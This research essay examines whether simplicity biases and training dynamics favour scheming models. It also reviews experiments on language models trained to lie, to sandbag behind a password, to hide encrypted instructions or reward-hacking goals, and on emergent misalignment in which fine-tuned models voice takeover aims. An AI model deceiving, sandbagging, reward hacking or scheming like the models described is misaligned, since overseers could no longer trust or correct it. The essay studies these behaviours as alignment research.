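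Even if runs with different random seeds produce the same model, the path of training may still matter. Almost every random starting point might lead to that model, while a deliberate change early in training, such as penalizing large weights for a hundred steps, leads to a different one. Random seeds would almost never produce the weights that result from such a change, so comparing seeds would not reveal the other model. In reinforcement learning, runs can also diverge because an agent's early behavior determines which situations it encounters and what it can learn from them.

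## Unlimited data against training limited by compute

Hubinger's argument about schemers starts from models that make no mistakes in training, even when their trainers search hard for them. Real training stops earlier, when the developers run out of data, money or time, and the model still makes plenty of mistakes. A preference for simplicity selects the simplest rule when several fit the training data perfectly, but until a rule does, simplicity is weighed against accuracy, and training can favor a longer rule that predicts better.

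### What unlimited data can eliminate

A rule that errs on a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)^n. A rule that errs on one in 10,000 inputs has a chance of about e^(−100) of fitting a million examples. As n grows, this chance approaches zero for every rule with a nonzero error rate on the training distribution. More data can't change the relative odds of the rules that remain.

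This reasoning holds only if the network can represent a rule that makes no mistakes and training can find it, which the parity experiments show is not guaranteed. The source of the data must also stay the same, and the data must be literally unlimited, because a rule that errs once in a trillion inputs has a 99.9% chance of making no mistakes on a billion examples. A schemer that waits for a rare opportunity could follow such a rule.

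Even unlimited data can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator if the two reporters agree on every label. Christiano and colleagues suggest collecting labels while a weak AI operates the vault, since people can detect any tampering it attempts, but both reporters would fit even a trillion such labels equally well.

Training a model continuously after its release doesn't remove the problem either. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger treats training as everything up to the point where the model could do something catastrophic before its developers could correct it, so even continuous training provides no data from after that point.

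### Double descent

Hubinger used double descent in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) to argue that a prior does not become steadily less important as datasets and models grow. One might expect otherwise because, in Bayesian inference, the data eventually outweigh the prior.

OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports that test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where a network is barely large enough to fit its training set. Such a network can fit the noise in the data in only a few ways, so training produces one of them even if it predicts new examples badly. A much larger network can fit the noise in many ways, and according to Hubinger's *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, SGD can then select the simplest. More data can even increase test error, because fitting the extra examples takes a larger network, so a network that was past the threshold can end up back at it.

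Hubinger calls the first fall in test error a "likelihood descent", in which networks fit the data increasingly well, and the second a "prior descent". Training error is already zero during the second, so any further improvement must come from the inductive bias. He concludes that larger networks with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones, ignoring the noise in their weights. Since he regards internal search procedures as simple, compressed policies, he expects the pressure toward them to persist as networks grow.

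Commenters questioned several steps. One pointed out that double descent disappears if developers stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving, as they usually do. Another noted that a Bayesian learner would apply its prior from the start, so it might never go through a stage of fitting noise. Hubinger replied that current machine learning may give the prior too little weight relative to the fit to the data.

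A third commenter objected that "simple" could mean either smooth or short to describe. A random walk can be smooth but take many bits to write down, while a tall square wave has a short description but sharp jumps. Penalizing large weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description, and rounding the weights shortens the description without making the network smoother. If SGD favors smooth functions, double descent gives little reason to expect compact search procedures.

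Hubinger also limited his claim to networks with zero training error. Before training error reaches zero, he wrote, a larger network can be more complex than a smaller one. He expected biases to matter in that case too, particularly after a short training run on little data.

### Grokking as a delayed switch

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and does no better than guessing on new ones. Much later in training, it starts to get the new ones right and may reach a perfect score. Researchers first saw this in small networks learning arithmetic. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger cites grokking as evidence of low path dependence, because the network arrives at the exact algorithm whatever it did in the long period beforehand.

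Description length explains why a network might switch from memorizing to a general rule. A memorized table grows with every example, while the rule stays the same length. If each answer is one of 97 numbers, a table of 4,000 unrelated answers takes about 26,400 bits. With only a few examples, the table is shorter than the rule, and Marty and colleagues point out that memorizing is then the best compression available.

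A network's size also limits how much it can memorize. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) describes an experiment that gave random labels to 12,769 pairs of inputs, so that networks could only memorize the labels. Larger networks memorized more of them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight in its networks. At that rate, memorizing the table of 4,000 answers needs about 33,600 weights, and a smaller network could fit the whole table only by learning a rule.

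*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that hundreds of language models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, memorized their training data until they reached a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. With larger datasets, they memorized less and generalized more. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also reports that language models gradually move from memorizing to generalizing once the dataset exceeds a certain size, which is larger for larger models.

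None of this establishes that networks grok because they prefer short programs. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney (2025) found that the usual simplicity bias of ReLU networks suits grokking tasks poorly, and that activation functions favoring more complex functions did better. The arithmetic rules in these tasks have short programs, so a strong bias toward one kind of simplicity can evidently slow a network in finding a rule that is simple in another sense.

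### When a longer rule pays for itself

Underfit training stops while more weights, data or steps would still lower the loss. Rules then compete as in the two-part code that Marty and colleagues used for colored digits, which adds the length of a rule to the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose adding some mechanism to a network takes 1,000 extra bits and saves 0.01 bits per example. The mechanism pays for itself after 1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000 examples:

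| Examples | Bits saved on errors | Change in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 900 more |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 fewer |

After a million examples, a learner that weights each option by 2^(−total bits) favors the longer rule by 2^9000 to 1. A length prior therefore doesn't keep a learner on simple rules when more complex ones predict better.

The same arithmetic shows how little a small difference in length matters in a long training run. If one model is 50 bits shorter than another, a difference in loss of

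50 / 10^12 = 5 × 10^(−11) bits per token

cancels that advantage over a trillion tokens. The 50 bits can decide the outcome only if the two models' losses are almost exactly equal.

### Which regime current training is in

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, is in the underfit regime. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a standard formula for the loss of a model with N weights after D tokens:

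L(N, D) = E + (N/N0)^(−α) + (D/D0)^(−β)

Here E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, and the other constants depend on the data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a model with more weights must train on fewer tokens. Developers call the split that gives the lowest loss compute-optimal. It leaves the last two terms above zero, so a larger model or more data would always reduce the loss further.

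Developers also have a reason to train a smaller model for longer than this. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so a model that will process a great deal of text takes less compute overall if N is small. Extra training tokens shrink the last term of the formula but don't change the term for N, so the model is still short of weights even after seeing a lot of data. Carlsmith's point that a smaller mechanism frees weights for other uses should apply especially well to such a model.

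Repeated data can bring a model closer to a perfect fit. Memorizing a passage that takes 1,000 bits to specify saves 1,000 bits each time the passage appears, so the savings exceed the bits stored once it appears twice. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights can store 5.4 billion bits. If each token contained 2 unpredictable bits (an invented figure), the model could memorize 2.7 billion tokens. Many passes over a small dataset could therefore produce a nearly perfect fit, while a dataset of a trillion tokens would be hundreds of times too large to memorize.

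Reinforcement learning provides far less feedback. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per episode, and only about 0.08 bits on average once the model passes 99% of the time. At that rate, a million episodes supply at most about 81,000 bits. More detailed scoring can supply more. The model may still be far from its best performance on hard tasks, but on tasks it has nearly mastered, rewards can rule out few of the remaining alternatives. Its behavior elsewhere must then depend largely on what it learned in pretraining and on the bias of the training method.

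### Learners with limited computing time

Solomonoff's theory allows a program to run for any length of time. Finzi and colleagues replace this ideal with a learner that has a fixed time limit T. It chooses the program P that minimizes

|P| + expected bits for the data, given P

among programs that finish within T. They call the length of the chosen program the data's epiplexity, and the second term its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure such a learner can extract, and the entropy measures what still looks random to it. Unlike a speed prior, this definition doesn't penalize running time below the limit.

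Even with unlimited data, training with limited compute may be unable to find the shortest program for the data. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a few random bits into a long string that looks random. Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that an efficient learner finds almost no structure in the output. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) describes a similar theorem, in which any efficient model that predicts such strings at least as well as uniform guessing must make nearly uniform predictions.

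A time limit can also make the best program longer. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of cells after many steps of a simple update rule. Networks with enough compute could learn the rule and apply it step by step, but those with less had to predict the final row directly. As compute increased, these smaller-budget networks apparently learned more patterns and how the patterns collide, so their estimated description length rose. Past a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step solution became better, and the estimated description length suddenly dropped.

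They regard this drop as unusual and expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data. Their formula for the limit of unlimited compute is consistent with this, since epiplexity grows as the number of tokens to the power 1 − β. If β were 0.3, ten times as much data would justify a program about five times as long.

### Compression bounds for language models

A time-limited learner may need a long program, but a trained model's description can still be much shorter than a list of its weights. This makes guarantees about generalization possible even for language models, which never fit their data perfectly. For an error rate measured on n independent examples, a model with an L-bit description has, with 99% confidence, a gap between training and test error of at most

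√((L ln 2 + ln 100) / 2n)

Take a model with 100 million weights, each stored in 16 bits, and a billion examples. The bound is 74 percentage points, which is nearly useless. If someone could describe the same model in 10 million bits, it would be 5.9 points. (Tokens from the same document are not independent, so a real bound for text needs more care.)

Finzi and colleagues estimate the length of such shorter descriptions by encoding the training process instead of the weights. The simpler method adds up the extra loss during training, as Marty and colleagues did, but it gives only a rough estimate because it subtracts one upper limit from another. The more rigorous method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher, and encodes only what the student needs to reproduce each generated example. The code's length is roughly the total difference between the teacher's predictions and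 the student's. This code describes the student exactly, so one could use it in a bound of this kind.

By the more rigorous method, structure made up a tiny fraction of the information in web text, chess games and small photographs. Web text had the most structure, and over 99% of the information in the photographs was random. But these measurements are description lengths in a language made up of an architecture and a training procedure. They don't show that the same models are short programs in Python, or that training found the shortest description available.

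### How the alignment arguments change

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the intended goal does better in training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. Suppose "go to the coin" takes 1,000 more bits to encode than "go right" and saves half a bit on each level with a moved coin (both figures are invented). It then saves 0.01 bits per level on average and makes up the extra 1,000 bits after 100,000 levels. If only 0.02% of levels had moved coins, that would take 10 million levels. With unlimited data, any share above zero would be enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free energy formula to make a similar point about misaligned shortcuts. More data can remove a bad rule only if the rule sometimes loses reward in training.

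When a reporter is trained to give honest answers, the translator and the simulator can fit the training labels equally well even if the predictor is far from a perfect fit. Ten thousand yes-or-no labels contain at most 10,000 bits, which would fit in about 2,800 weights at 3.6 bits each. A reporter attached to a large model could easily fit them all, so a bias would still have to determine which of the two training produces. Labeling mistakes favor the simulator. Suppose the translator is 1,000 bits shorter, but one label in 10,000 is wrong and the simulator predicts every mistake. The simulator then saves about 0.0015 bits per label, which makes up for its extra length after about 680,000 labels.

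Hubinger's comparison of schemers with aligned models changes more, because it assumes that both perform perfectly. Carlsmith estimated that a simple goal could save at most 50 bits, or only about 14 weights at 3.6 bits each. In an underfit model, the extra reasoning that scheming requires could easily matter more than this saving, as could any performance benefit from a schemer's motive to do well. Nobody has measured either effect. Both might be smaller than the random variation between training batches, in which case the outcome could depend on the path of training instead.

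The counting argument has the same weakness. With the invented figures used earlier, Hubinger's version gives schemers an advantage of 1,024 to 1, or 10 bits, because so many schemers are possible. Over a trillion tokens, a difference in loss of 10^(−11) bits per token cancels that advantage. The count can still matter in later training on tasks where every candidate performs equally well, but the argument then has to start from the pretrained model rather than from all possible programs.

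Limits on computing time also count against the original malign-prior argument and against Hubinger's answer to Kirk, in which a model works out human concepts from physics as it runs. Both rely on computations far too long for any network to carry out. If only such a computation could predict a pattern in the data, the pattern looks like noise to a learner with a time limit.

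## Evidence from language models about honesty and learned goals

The networks in most training experiments are too small to represent what people believe or what a developer wants. Language models learn about both from text, so researchers can use them to build rough versions of the disputed cases, such as a model that could answer truthfully but doesn't, or one that acquires a trait nobody intended.

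### Models trained to answer falsely

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, more specialized dataset. The models learned to answer correctly when the question contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition questions with "Bob", for example, they learned to accept a result only if its first digit was one too high.

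The researchers then tried to read the correct answer from the model's activations with probes, which are simple linear formulas applied to one layer. They trained the probes only on questions with Alice's name, where the model's answer matches the truth. The rules "report what is true" and "report what the model will answer" therefore fit the training data equally well, but they conflict on Bob's questions.

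Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the hardest test, they trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on Alice's. It therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between those two probes, and it closed 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

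A probe of a given type has the same number of weights whichever rule it learns, and the rule it learned depended partly on the layer, so this is not evidence about program length. Two methods that make little use of labels rarely followed the model's false answers, but they were less accurate to begin with.

Anthropic researchers later compared ways of making models honest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, used five settings in which a version of the company's Claude model gives false answers:

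| Setting | Why the model answers falsely | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Role pressure | the prompt gives it a role, such as campaign worker | it answers correctly without the role |
| Harm pressure | the user implies a harmful purpose | it answers the neutral version correctly |
| Password | it learned to imitate a weaker model unless a password appears | it answers correctly with the password |
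| Secret instruction | it learned to obey encrypted instructions and deny having any | it obeys them |
| Hidden goal | it learned to exploit flaws in a scoring system and deny it | certain prompts bring out what it was trained to do |

The researchers used no labels from these settings when they fine-tuned the models on unrelated confessions, in which an assistant admits that it was given a harmful instruction or that it lied earlier. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and also prompting the models to be honest raised it to 65%. The hidden goal was the hardest to elicit.

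Even without honesty training, showing a model its own statement in a separate conversation and asking whether it was false detected lies fairly well. This method scored 0.82 on average, on the same scale as the probes, and the best honesty training raised the score to 0.88. Training a model to lie had not taught it to defend the lie in other conversations. Wang and colleagues consider this some evidence that consistent deception may not arise easily by default, but they had made little effort to build a model that deceives consistently.

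Wang and colleagues dropped linear probes after the probes did badly in their first tests. Probes may have done better on the quirky models because Mallen and colleagues trained each one on the same kind of question they later tested it on, whereas Wang and colleagues did not allow any labels from the test settings.

### Would a human simulator pass these tests?

In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the concern is that a system will report what a person would believe instead of the truth. The experiments with quirky models tested a different alternative to the truth. The researchers knew the correct answers to Bob's questions, so a probe that reported what a well-informed person believes would have scored exactly as well as one that reported the truth.

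Some of Bob's mistakes resemble human ones. In one dataset he judges whether one sentence implies another by looking for words such as "not", a shortcut based on known flaws in human-made datasets. But nobody trained a probe on labels from a person who makes those mistakes. A closer test would take labels from someone who knows less than the model, train a probe on the questions that person gets right, and test it on the ones they get wrong. The researchers would still need to know more than the labeler to mark the results, and Mallen and colleagues explain that nobody can do this when experts themselves don't know the answers.

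The secret instructions come closer because they are in a cipher that shifts each letter by 19 places, and a supervisor who can't read it can't tell whether the model is being honest. A reporter that simulated this supervisor would not reveal the instruction. With the best combination of training and prompting, Claude's honesty rate here was near or above 80%. In one case, Claude correctly decoded an instruction to "treat each moment like high drama", as a direct translator would.

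However, a model trained on human text has surely seen explanations of shift ciphers, which are thousands of years old. A simulator of a well-read person would decode the instruction too. The original worry was about facts that no person could work out, and an experiment can't include any if its designers know the answers. These studies show that truthful answers can generalize beyond the labeled cases, but the human simulator might have done as well in nearly all of them.

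### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on confessions about dangerous car-repair advice helped make Claude honest about ciphers, and the effects of narrow training on bad behavior can spread similarly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that when asked about unrelated matters, the model then expressed a willingness to kill humans and a goal of taking over the world, though the training data contained nothing like this. Models trained on secure code showed no such change. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

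Other researchers produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, that also makes models broadly misaligned.

The trait that spreads can also be harmless. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described "weird generalization", in which a narrow behavior in the training data changes a model's behavior more broadly. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests for one such change with 81 prompts that check whether a model behaves like a person living in the 19th century. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case at OpenAI in which training rewarded metaphors about creatures when a prompt asked for a nerdy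 personality, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they were irrelevant.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on models that learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores their work. Zhao and colleagues cite the report as a case where models that learned to hack under one prompt kept hacking under prompts that explicitly prohibited it.

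### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the misalignment caused by insecure code in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model twice with different seeds and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The original study's most prominent figures came from eight questions that its authors picked after seeing the results. The misalignment rate was 20% on these questions and 6% on the 48 chosen in advance.

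Misalignment seems to spread more reliably from training on advice than from training on code. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as programming exercises, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. These and similar changes of format cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%, so format explains part of the difference between datasets.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar problem in attempts to undo the effect. They alternately trained a Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment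 also shifts substantially when different AI judges score the same answers.

The effect is therefore real but uneven. It is also not evidence of scheming, because these models' intentions are stated in their outputs. Reports on incidents in 2026 can't provide that evidence either. Investigators may infer an agent's motive in one episode from its actions and written reasoning, but a motive such as a wish to score well could come from fitness-seeking, scheming or a narrow habit.

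### A shorter change, or a ready-made character?

Suppose the training data contain only risky financial advice. "Give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about money" fit them equally well, yet models often learn the broad rule. One explanation is that it takes a smaller change to the weights. If W stands for the model before fine-tuning, and K(r | W) for the bits needed to add a rule r to it, then

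K(narrow rule | W) ≈ K(broad rule | W) + K(test for financial questions | W)

If the test takes 10 bits, a prior over changes favors the broad rule by 1,024 to 1. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, by Soligo, Turner and others, compares the broad and narrow solutions directly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its finding as the broad solution being much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient change lowers the loss a great deal for its size, and a stable one still works when the weights are slightly disturbed. Stability is close to having a large volume in weight space.

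However, neither measure is a program length. A language model already represents the topic of a question, so the test might need only a pointer to that representation, and the difference in bits could be very small.

The other explanation is that pretraining supplied a ready-made character. To predict human writing, a model has to represent many kinds of author, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code then acts as evidence about who is writing. Suppose a malicious author is at first a million times less probable than a helpful one, and each flawed program is 1% more probable if the author is malicious. After 5,400 examples, the number Schreiber and Goldstein used, a Bayesian learner would multiply the odds by

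1.01^5,400 ≈ 10^23

and become practically certain that the author is malicious. (Except for the number of examples, the figures are invented.) Such an author would also give cruel answers about other things. Researchers at OpenAI found internal features resembling a misaligned persona that can steer the effect, as Li and colleagues report.

The two explanations overlap, because adopting a character that the model already represents is also a short change. They differ most clearly on traits that never appear in the fine-tuning data. If training on harmful financial advice leads to harmful medical advice, the lack of a test for topic in the learned rule is enough to explain it. But a missing test can't explain a model trained on insecure code talking about taking over the world, or one trained on odd musical tastes becoming malicious, because the new trait was never part of the rule. Something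 has to connect the two traits, and human writing is the obvious source of that connection.

### Evidence for each explanation

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models to show one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or hacking tests, under one of 15 prompts. They first measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their average under its default prompt. The closer a prompt was to the default, the more widely the behavior learned under it tended to spread to other prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. They conclude that a default character underlies the model's behavior everywhere, and that training that changes this character also changes behavior under other prompts.

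This supports a role for characters, but the goblin result also supports the other explanation, since a behavior can evidently spread without a matching character. Models trained to mention goblins in every answer under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also did so under other prompts, though few authors in the pretraining data can have written that way.

Li and colleagues argue against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona. For each test question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the center of the fine-tuning data. Questions closer to the center drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told ordinary models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. They also found that two datasets can misalign the same model in different ways.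 They extracted a direction from the activations of a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from the activations of a model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

These results might fit several characters, if each appeared most strongly in situations like those in its training data, but they don't fit a single villain who appears everywhere. The distance measure failed to predict how answers change when someone rephrases a question or adds random words to it.

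If small changes to the weights explained how unsafe behavior spreads from the training domain to others, one might expect penalties on the size or complexity of the change to affect the spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They measured how the rate of unsafe behavior in another domain rises with the rate in the training domain. They converted each rate to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The converted rates follow a straight line, and its slope measures the spread. With a slope of 0.63, for example, a rise in unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84% would go with a rise in unsafe home repair advice from 50% to about 74%. With a slope of 0.37, the second rate would reach only 64%.

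For one Qwen model, neither weight decay nor restricting the update to a few dimensions changed any slope by more than 0.13. This is only weak evidence against the shorter-change explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning may already find the small, broad change, in which case the penalties would have nothing to alter. Training only the last three layers lowered the same model's slopes by a median of 0.28. Both explanations are consistent with this, because the earlier layers may hold the character, or they may already have identified the topic, which would make a narrow rule easy to add in the last three.

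The order of learning is harder to interpret. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding skill by the last checkpoint before broad misalignment appeared. The models may have switched late to a more efficient solution, as in grokking, or they may have been moving toward the broad solution all along, since the narrow and broad solutions both include the skill. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule to look for a solution that fit the financial data equally well with less broad misalignment, and found none.

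A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning partly erases earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Any test of the two main explanations therefore needs a comparison with harmless data of the same kind.

### What would tell them apart

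The clearest experiment would pretrain two models on nearly identical text, except that the people who write insecure code are villains in one version and well-meaning beginners in the other. Researchers would then fine-tune both models on the same insecure code. They would also train each model directly to act like the villain, to act like the beginner, and to follow the narrow coding rule, and measure how large and how stable each change is.

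The results would favor the character explanation if the fine-tuned models became villains or beginners depending on what the text said about such people, even when another solution took a smaller and more stable change. They would favor the shorter-change explanation if training produced the smallest change regardless of what the text said. If the text also determined which change was smallest, the two explanations would describe the same process. An easier experiment would teach a model two invented habits that no author in the text combines, remove both, and then retrain one. The other habit should not return unless the model had learned to associate the two.

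None of the fine-tuning experiments described here varied the pretraining text, but Zhang and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that alignment-related tendencies from pretraining still influence models later. Zhang and colleagues also compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they were built from, before any safety training. On two large sets of questions, the correlation between the two models' scores averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model explains part of the pattern, and the fine-tuning data must explain much of the rest.

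### Pretraining as the prior

Both explanations replace the prior in most alignment arguments. A prior over all programs compares complete models by their total length, K(r). Fine-tuning starts from one particular model and changes it in small steps, so the relevant length is K(r | W). The order of two goals can reverse between these measures:

| Goal | Bits from scratch | Bits given the pretrained model |
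|---|---|---|
| Act like a human villain | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Maximize hydrogen | 1,000 | 60 |

With these invented figures, a prior over all programs favors hydrogen by 2^999,000 to 1, while a prior that starts from the pretrained model favors the villain by 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to one. The second prior favors the villain, despite its complexity, because the model has already learned to write like one. The length of a goal's description from scratch is therefore a poor guide to which goal fine-tuning will produce. This isn't necessarily reassuring, since human writing contains schemers as well as honest people.

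Fine-tuning also appears to reuse representations the model already has. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty direction, extracted from the model before fine-tuning, to the fine-tuned model's activations raised the score to 79.4%. The misaligned model had kept a usable representation of honesty, consistent with Kirk's point about pointers.

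Each later stage of training changes the prior again. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would by default, then taught it reward hacking under that prompt. A model trained on the same hacking examples without the first step hacked 18.5 percentage points more often under the playful prompt than under others. The first step removed this difference, so the hacking became general across prompts, even though that step had nothing to do with hacking.
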